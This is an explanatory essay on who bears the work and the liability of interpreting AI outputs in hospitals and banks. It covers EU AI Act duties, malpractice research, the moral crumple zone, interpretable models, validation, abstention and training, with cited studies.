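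The Commission may also narrow these duties. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the law, it has a new power to limit some requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. Medical devices could be among them. The Commission must specify any limits by 2 August 2027, and they must not reduce the overall level of protection. The power does not cover Article 26, so hospitals would keep their duty to support staff even if the vendor's duties changed.

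Fraud investigators at banks may get none of this help, because the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

### Malpractice and the doctor who uses a tool

The United States has no equivalent of Article 26, and ordinary malpractice law mostly determines whether a doctor is liable for a decision made with AI. A patient generally has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning the care a reasonably competent doctor would have given, and that this caused an injury. Details vary by state, and courts have decided few cases involving modern AI.

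In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen consider an AI tool that recommends an unusually high dose of a cancer drug. A doctor who follows the advice and harms the patient could be liable, because the dose departed from standard care. A doctor who gives the usual dose is generally not liable, even if the higher one would have worked better. This encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they already intended to do, at least until following it becomes standard practice.

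Jurors may not follow the rule exactly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had received advice from an AI and chosen a dose that harmed a patient. They varied whether the AI had recommended the usual dose and whether the doctor had followed its advice.

| AI's advice | Doctor's choice | Likely position under the traditional rule | How participants judged the doctor |
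|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | Followed it | Protected | More leniently than a doctor who rejected the same advice |
| Usual dose | Gave an unusual dose | Exposed | More harshly than a doctor who followed the same advice |
| Unusual dose | Followed it | Exposed | No clear disadvantage from following the advice |
| Unusual dose | Gave the usual dose | Protected | No clear advantage from rejecting the advice |

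Rejecting the AI's unusual advice did not protect doctors as the traditional rule suggests it should. A doctor worried about being sued might therefore feel safer following the AI's advice, though participants still preferred standard care when the AI recommended it.

In a randomised study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often when an AI had detected the problem than when the radiologist had worked without one. For the brain bleed, nearly three-quarters did so, compared with a little over half. Participants tended to judge the radiologist less harshly if they knew that the AI often raised false alarms.

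That information matters because a court sees only the case that went wrong. Suppose a sepsis tool raises 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are correct. Staff dismiss 600 of the 800 false alerts and 20 of the correct ones. Their dismissals are right 97 per cent of the time, but only the 20 patients whose correct alerts were dismissed have a reason to sue. In each of those cases, the hospital's records may show that the software gave a warning and that somebody dismissed it. Staff can protect themselves by acting on every alert, but then many patients will get antibiotics they don't need.

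In both experiments, people judged short written accounts, with no lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion between jurors. The experiments also focused on the doctor, so they do not show how jurors would divide blame among a doctor, a hospital and a vendor.

### How a bank employee's position differs

A loan officer who passes on a model's wrong refusal is much less likely to be sued than a doctor who acts on a model's wrong advice. The duties to give accurate reasons and not to discriminate apply mainly to the lender, and an employer is usually liable for what its staff do in the course of their work. Hospitals are often liable for their employees too, but a patient can also sue the doctor personally. If an insurer pays a claim on the doctor's behalf, the payment is recorded in a national database that hospitals must check before they let a doctor practise there.

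Lending also involves less liability to begin with, because a bank generally has no duty to lend to anyone. If a bank refuses a reliable applicant because its model is poor, the applicant may have no claim against anybody, as long as the bank gives accurate reasons and does not discriminate.

Bank staff can still be personally liable. In 2017, the former chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram agreed to pay $250,000 over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. But he ran the compliance programme, unlike an investigator who reviews its alerts.

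For most front-line bank staff, the responsibility is more personal than legal. A loan officer like the one who had to apologise to his friend may lose a customer's trust or get a complaint on his record over a decision he had no power to change.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, Elish called this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can absorb the blame and so protect the system and the organisation behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

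One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control room light suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The design of the controls misled the operators, who made the accident worse and received much of the blame. A nurse who dismisses an alert because its listed factors look harmless could be in a similar position if the real reason for the score was not on the list.

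Elish's examples show that this can happen, but not how often. Her main cases come from nuclear power and aviation, where investigators study accidents in detail. A wrong credit score or a missed case of sepsis rarely gets such attention. The person nearest the patient does not always get the blame, either. The families who sued over nH Predict blamed the insurer, not the doctors.

### Whether oversight rules excuse poor tools

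In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules meant to protect people can make the problem worse. He reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and compared their assumptions with research on how people use such tools. He concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong.

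Green also argues that these policies make flawed algorithms more acceptable. Suppose a hospital committee worries that a sepsis score is unreliable for older patients. The vendor replies that a nurse will always make the final decision, and the committee approves the score. If nurses cannot tell which scores are wrong, the patients are no safer, but the hospital has stopped looking for a better tool and can blame a nurse for the next mistake.

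The *JAMA* experiment with biased models supports the first part of this argument, because clinicians shown heat maps still made worse diagnoses than they did without AI. The second part is harder to test, because researchers would need to find tools that institutions adopted only because they could promise human oversight.

Green's criticism also applies less to the AI Act than to a policy that relies only on a human reviewer, because the Act separately requires high-risk systems to meet standards for data, accuracy and risk management. A vendor therefore cannot excuse an inaccurate model by putting a person in charge of it. But Green would go further than Article 14 and require institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, before they adopt it.

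### What only the end-user can do

Many clinicians would object to handing this responsibility to anyone else. A doctor who prescribes a drug must be able to justify it to the patient, and cannot reasonably answer that the software chose it. If responsibility moved entirely to the vendor, doctors would also have less reason to check the software's advice.

The end-user also has information that the model lacks. The Zurich doctors could see when a patient could no longer move an arm, and the branch managers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed knew why some customers had gone bankrupt. No vendor or validator could supply this information for every case.

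These are good reasons to leave the final judgement about a case to the professional, but they do not cover everything that end-users have to work out. A nurse is the right person to notice that a patient's heart is racing because he has just climbed the stairs. But the vendor and hospital are better placed to discover that the developers trained the model on younger patients, or that two correlated inputs have made its explanation misleading, because they can investigate those problems once for all users.

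Knowing the case is also of little use without the power to act on it, which the branch managers mostly lacked.

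## What reduces the need for end-users to interpret

A bank or hospital can choose a model that needs less interpretation, or give the interpretation to someone with more time and information. Helping end-users such as nurses and loan officers interpret outputs themselves may improve decisions, but it leaves them with at least as much to do.

### Models that people can read

Some intensive care patients have seizures without visible convulsions, so hospitals monitor their brain activity with electrodes (an EEG). Doctors can estimate a patient's seizure risk with a points-based score called 2HELPS2B. According to *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, it has six items: the patient's history of seizures and five EEG patterns. One item is worth two points and the others are worth one each. In the data used to build the score, patients with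 zero points had a seizure risk of about 5 per cent, and those with three points had a risk of about 50 per cent.

A doctor can add up the points in a risk score without a computer and see where each one came from. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) describes a seizure score of this kind that researchers built with Massachusetts General Hospital, using an algorithm that learns the points from patient records. Nobody has to interpret the total, but a neurologist still has to recognise the EEG patterns, which takes extensive training.

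An additive model is more flexible. It gives each input a curve instead of a fixed number of points, and adds up the heights of the curves:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Here p is the predicted risk, β₀ is a starting value, and each f is the curve for one input. Suppose a credit model starts at -2.0. An applicant's one missed payment adds 0.5, debts equal to 45 per cent of income add 0.6, and eight years in the same job subtract 0.3. The total is -1.2, which converts to a default risk of 23 per cent. If the curve for missed payments gives -0.3 for none, the same applicant with no missed payments would have a total of -2.0 and a risk of 12 per cent. A loan officer could read these contributions off three charts. The charts are faithful to the model because it uses the same curves to make its prediction.

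Readable curves also let experts correct a model before anyone uses it. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described an additive model that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. It had learned this because hospitals had treated these patients as emergencies, and the extra care had saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. Doctors could see the mistake in the model and developers could remove it, so nurses would not have had to notice it in an individual patient's score.

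Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article that institutions should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. If a post-hoc explanation matched a model in every case, it could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its reader cannot tell which. Rudin also doubts that opaque models are usually more accurate. When the inputs are meaningful in themselves, as income and blood pressure are, many models tend to predict about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, adds that combining messy data with a complicated black box leads to worse decisions in practice.

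### How much accuracy they give up

The broadest recent comparison supports Rudin on tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. But a bank choosing a model for its own data also needs to know how much accuracy it could lose on a single dataset.

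Researchers often measure this with the AUROC. In lending, the AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen borrower who defaults than to a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) trained models on Lending Club loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on later loans. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) used a standard dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers. *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* (Dueñas-Ruiz, Manzano Nieves and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths in intensive care by taking an established points score for organ failure and relearning its thresholds and points from the records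 of 208 US hospitals. The table also includes results from *Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients* and *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026).

| Prediction | Interpretable model | AUROC | Opaque model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, Lending Club | Additive | 0.674 | XGBoost | 0.669 |
| Default, Taiwan | Logistic regression | 0.719 | XGBoost | 0.775 |
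| Death in intensive care | Points score | 0.811 | XGBoost | 0.818 |
| Long hospital stay | Logistic regression | 0.728 | XGBoost | 0.728 |
| Kidney dataset | Logistic regression | 0.688 | TabPFN | 0.818 |

The kidney result is the worst of the nine clinical datasets in that paper. On the other eight, logistic regression came within 0.02 of TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to work with tables, and did slightly better on two. Both large gaps in the table involve logistic regression, which cannot fit a curved relationship. An additive model can, so it might narrow the gaps.

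Each of these comparisons has weaknesses. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune XGBoost extensively, which may have made the additive model look better by comparison. Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues had to leave 90 per cent of patients out of their main analysis because at least one measurement was missing, and they have not yet tested their score on data from new hospitals. Newer opaque models could also widen the gap. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a broad benchmark in which a recent version of TabPFN clearly beat well-tuned tree models. However, *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) found that a later version performed much worse than XGBoost on two intensive care datasets.

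A small gain in accuracy may not be worth the extra interpretation. *Optimizing cardiovascular disease diagnosis through machine learning models* reports that XGBoost beat logistic regression by 0.018, a statistically significant difference. But a hospital would also need to know how many patients would get a different diagnosis, and whether staff could tell when XGBoost was wrong.

Explanation tools may encourage developers to choose opaque models. In *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease*, a simple regression, which needs no explanation tool, performed about as well as XGBoost. The developers chose XGBoost for deployment, partly because it handles missing data better and partly because SHAP, an explanation tool, could explain its individual predictions.

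### Where readable models fall short

Scorecards and additive models need inputs that mean something on their own. A single pixel of a chest X-ray doesn't, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. Free text is difficult too, because the word "infection" in a clinical note means something different after "no sign of". A hospital could use a neural network to extract facts from the note and put them into a scorecard, but someone would then have to check the extraction.

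*Interpretable Machine Learning* claims that researchers have built interpretable networks for images without losing accuracy. Some of these networks justify a result by matching parts of the image to stored examples. A radiologist can compare each part with its match, but still has to work out how they are supposed to be alike. These matches are more informative than a heat map, but much harder to read than six items and a total.

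Additive models can also become hard to read. Schwartz and colleagues allowed their model to combine pairs of inputs, and it learned that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large ones. The separate curves for income and loan size made financial sense. Accuracy barely fell when they left out all the pairs, or when they cut the inputs from 86 to ten. If a lender simplifies its model like this before launch, its loan officers don't have to explain strange reasons to customers.

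A lender can also combine the two kinds of model. Kanziga and colleagues started with a logistic regression and trained XGBoost to correct its errors. On the Taiwanese data, the combination was as accurate as XGBoost alone. They then measured how much of each prediction came from the logistic regression, the readable part.

The study used survey data from four East African countries to see who would get the less readable predictions, with bank account ownership as a stand-in for creditworthiness. Predictions for rural people were 18 percentage points more likely to depend heavily on the opaque part than predictions for urban people. The gap was 32 points between people with at most a primary education and those with more schooling. The way the study defined its measure may explain part of these gaps, because the measure tends to be lower for people who the regression predicts are unlikely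 to have an account. A lender that used such a model would still need to check that its poorest applicants were not getting the worst explanations.

### Whether validation matters more than explanation

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods cannot show whether a single prediction is right, partly because people have to guess what a heat map means. They thought explanations could help developers find faults, but that thorough validation on many different groups would protect patients better. Doctors already prescribe some drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

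Critics reply that a doctor cannot decide how to treat an individual patient from average results alone. Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis model on 1,000 patients. The model is right about 900 of them, but about only 26 of the 50 who are having chemotherapy. The 90 per cent average is accurate, but for chemotherapy patients the model is little better than chance.

The reply is correct about averages, but it does not follow that an explanation would help. If the explanation lists a fast heartbeat first, the nurse still cannot tell from it that the model does badly on chemotherapy patients. Validators can find this out by reporting results for each group, and the hospital can then turn the alert off for those patients. Validators cannot test every combination of illnesses, so clinicians will always have to use some judgement about unusual patients.

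Much of the validation has not happened, which is the greater problem for the validation argument. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised in the US, of which only 22 had evidence from randomised trials, while 148 had been through other prospective tests and 144 through tests on past data. Even good evidence may not satisfy patients. In another study they cite, 58 per cent of participants were uncomfortable with an AI system that was more than 98 per cent accurate but could not be explained.

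### Testing and monitoring by the institution

Testing by an institution can reveal failures that a nurse would not see. University of Michigan researchers ran Epic's original sepsis model on the records of about 38,000 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it would have raised an alert for 18 per cent of all patients. A nurse answering one alert at a time would see the false alarms but could not count the patients for whom no alert appeared. Epic later overhauled the model.

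Models also need checking after launch, because patients and treatments change. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts after the pandemic changed its mix of patients and caused many false alarms. This spared clinicians from having to interpret a large number of alerts, and only the hospital could have done it.

The main expense in evaluating an AI tool is staff time. The Coalition for Health AI's *Case Study* (2026) reports that leaders at 15 health systems spent between two weeks and two months evaluating a single tool. Missing documents and repeated questions to vendors took up much of that time. A small hospital might not be able to spare the staff. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) describes the coalition's plan for a network of independent laboratories that would test tools for hospitals, using data representative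 of each region's patients.

Institutions can also have specialists screen AI outputs before front-line staff see them. The best evidence comes from Kaiser Permanente, where remote nurses check warnings about deteriorating patients. In 2020, Gabriel Escobar and colleagues compared hospitals that had started using the system with those still waiting for it. Patients whose condition reached the alert threshold were about 16 per cent less likely to die within 30 days if their hospital was using the system. The study was not randomised. The researchers also evaluated the predictions, the remote nurses and the hospital's response together, so they did not test whether patients would have done just as well if the warnings had gone straight to the ward.

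### Voluntary model cards

Because the federal source attributes are about to end, hospitals may depend more on voluntary documentation. California's attorney general wrote that the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) had deployed its model cards in 36 health systems. But his source, CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025), lists 36 organisations that support the cards, which does not necessarily mean they use them to choose tools. Only 12 of the 36 are health systems, and Becker's Hospital Review's *12 health systems back AI ‘nutrition labels’* gives the same count. Another 19 are companies that sell AI products, and the other five include the American Heart Association and a consultancy.

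The cards cover a tool's intended use, performance and risks, and the coalition publishes them in an open registry. In the coalition's 2026 case study, one vendor, Nabla, found that it already had most of the information but had never organised it. Organising it let Nabla answer hospitals' basic questions earlier. That could save hospital committees some time, but the case study does not measure how much or show whether any hospital bought a better tool. Health systems also told the coalition that they needed information the cards did not fully cover, such as how the vendor would monitor the tool and respond to incidents.

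### Models that leave some cases alone

A model's output can show uncertainty, for example by giving a 20 per cent risk of sepsis instead of a red warning. This helps only if about 20 in 100 patients given that figure have sepsis. A readable model does not guarantee accurate probabilities. Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues found that their new points score ranked patients better than the old one but did worse on some measures of how accurate its probabilities were. Clinicians may also rely too heavily on a model whose output seems certain, as one experiment in Jackson and colleagues' review found.

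A model can also abstain, giving no answer when it is too uncertain. Suppose a model is correct for 900 of 1,000 patients, including only 140 of the 200 hardest cases. If it abstains on those 200, it is correct for 760 of the remaining 800, or 95 per cent. The clinician has to judge the hardest cases without the model's help, but avoids 60 wrong answers that might have been persuasive.

In 2025, Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported a large test of this approach in routine German breast screening. In the study, 119 radiologists read mammograms from 463,094 women, some with AI support and some without. The software marked scans as normal when its confidence was high and left uncertain scans unmarked. If it rated a scan highly suspicious, it gave no alert unless a radiologist judged the scan normal. It then prompted a second look and showed where to look.

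Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, and called back a similar share of women for further tests. The second-look warning appeared for about 1.5 per cent of the scans in the AI group and led radiologists to find 204 cancers. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. But a randomised Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, also published in 2025, found a similar benefit from using AI to decide which scans needed two radiologists. Radiologists detected 29 per cent more cancers in the AI group, with 44 per cent fewer readings.

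COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, also abstains when a patient's data look too different from its training data, labeling the case indeterminate instead of giving a risk. In a before-and-after study, the San Diego team estimated that deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after the launch. The study cannot separate the effect of abstaining from that of the alerts, staff training or other changes at the hospitals.

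### Deciding before seeing the output

The German software's second-look warning also made radiologists reach their own judgement first. This is meant to keep them from simply adopting the model's answer, but experiments suggest it has a drawback.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people online to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or click to request it. These participants were less likely to follow wrong suggestions than those who immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation. They also tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most.

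Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded an opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. If the model is very accurate, recording an opinion first could therefore do more harm than good. It also takes time, so it is poorly suited to an emergency nurse but perhaps reasonable for a radiologist or a loan officer reviewing a large business loan.

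### Training

Training can correct simple misunderstandings, such as the belief among some doctors at Duke that Sepsis Watch did not make predictions. It is less clear whether training helps people notice a model's mistakes.

In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice for three cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the other half.

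All 44 doctors had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped; untrained doctors might have done even worse. But after 20 hours of training, far more than most staff are likely to get for one tool, the doctors were still vulnerable to bad advice. To measure the benefit of training, a hospital could train staff on half its wards before launching a tool and the rest a few months later, and in between compare how often each group accepted the tool's mistakes.

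### What has been tested in real work

| Remedy | Effect on the end-user's interpretation work | Evidence from real work |
|---|---|---|
| Points-based scores | Remove most of it | Long use in lending, and a small hospital study of 2HELPS2B |
| Additive models | Remove much of it | The recent comparisons used past records |
| Local validation and monitoring | Move it to the institution | Michigan found a poor model and later switched off its alerts |
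| Specialist screening | Moves it to other staff | Fewer deaths at Kaiser Permanente, as part of a wider system |
| Voluntary model cards | May help the institution do it | Some use, but no measured outcome from the coalition |
| Stated uncertainty | Helps the user do it | Mostly experiments, with mixed results |
| Abstention | Leaves hard cases to the user, without advice | Breast screening and COMPOSER |
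| Deciding first | Adds a step | Breast screening, as part of a wider system |
| Training | Helps the user do it | Part of several launches, but not tested separately |

*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes a hospital that added the 2HELPS2B score to its EEG reports. Doctors then monitored low-risk patients for less time. None of those patients had a visible seizure after monitoring stopped, but the researchers could not rule out hidden seizures without an EEG.

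Most of the hospital studies measured deaths, cancers or hours of monitoring, not how long staff spent working out what an output meant. They are therefore better evidence that a remedy helps patients than that it reduces interpretation work. A bank could measure this work directly by timing how long loan officers spend on each case, and testing whether they can correctly explain a refusal to a customer, before and after it replaces an opaque model with one the officers can read.
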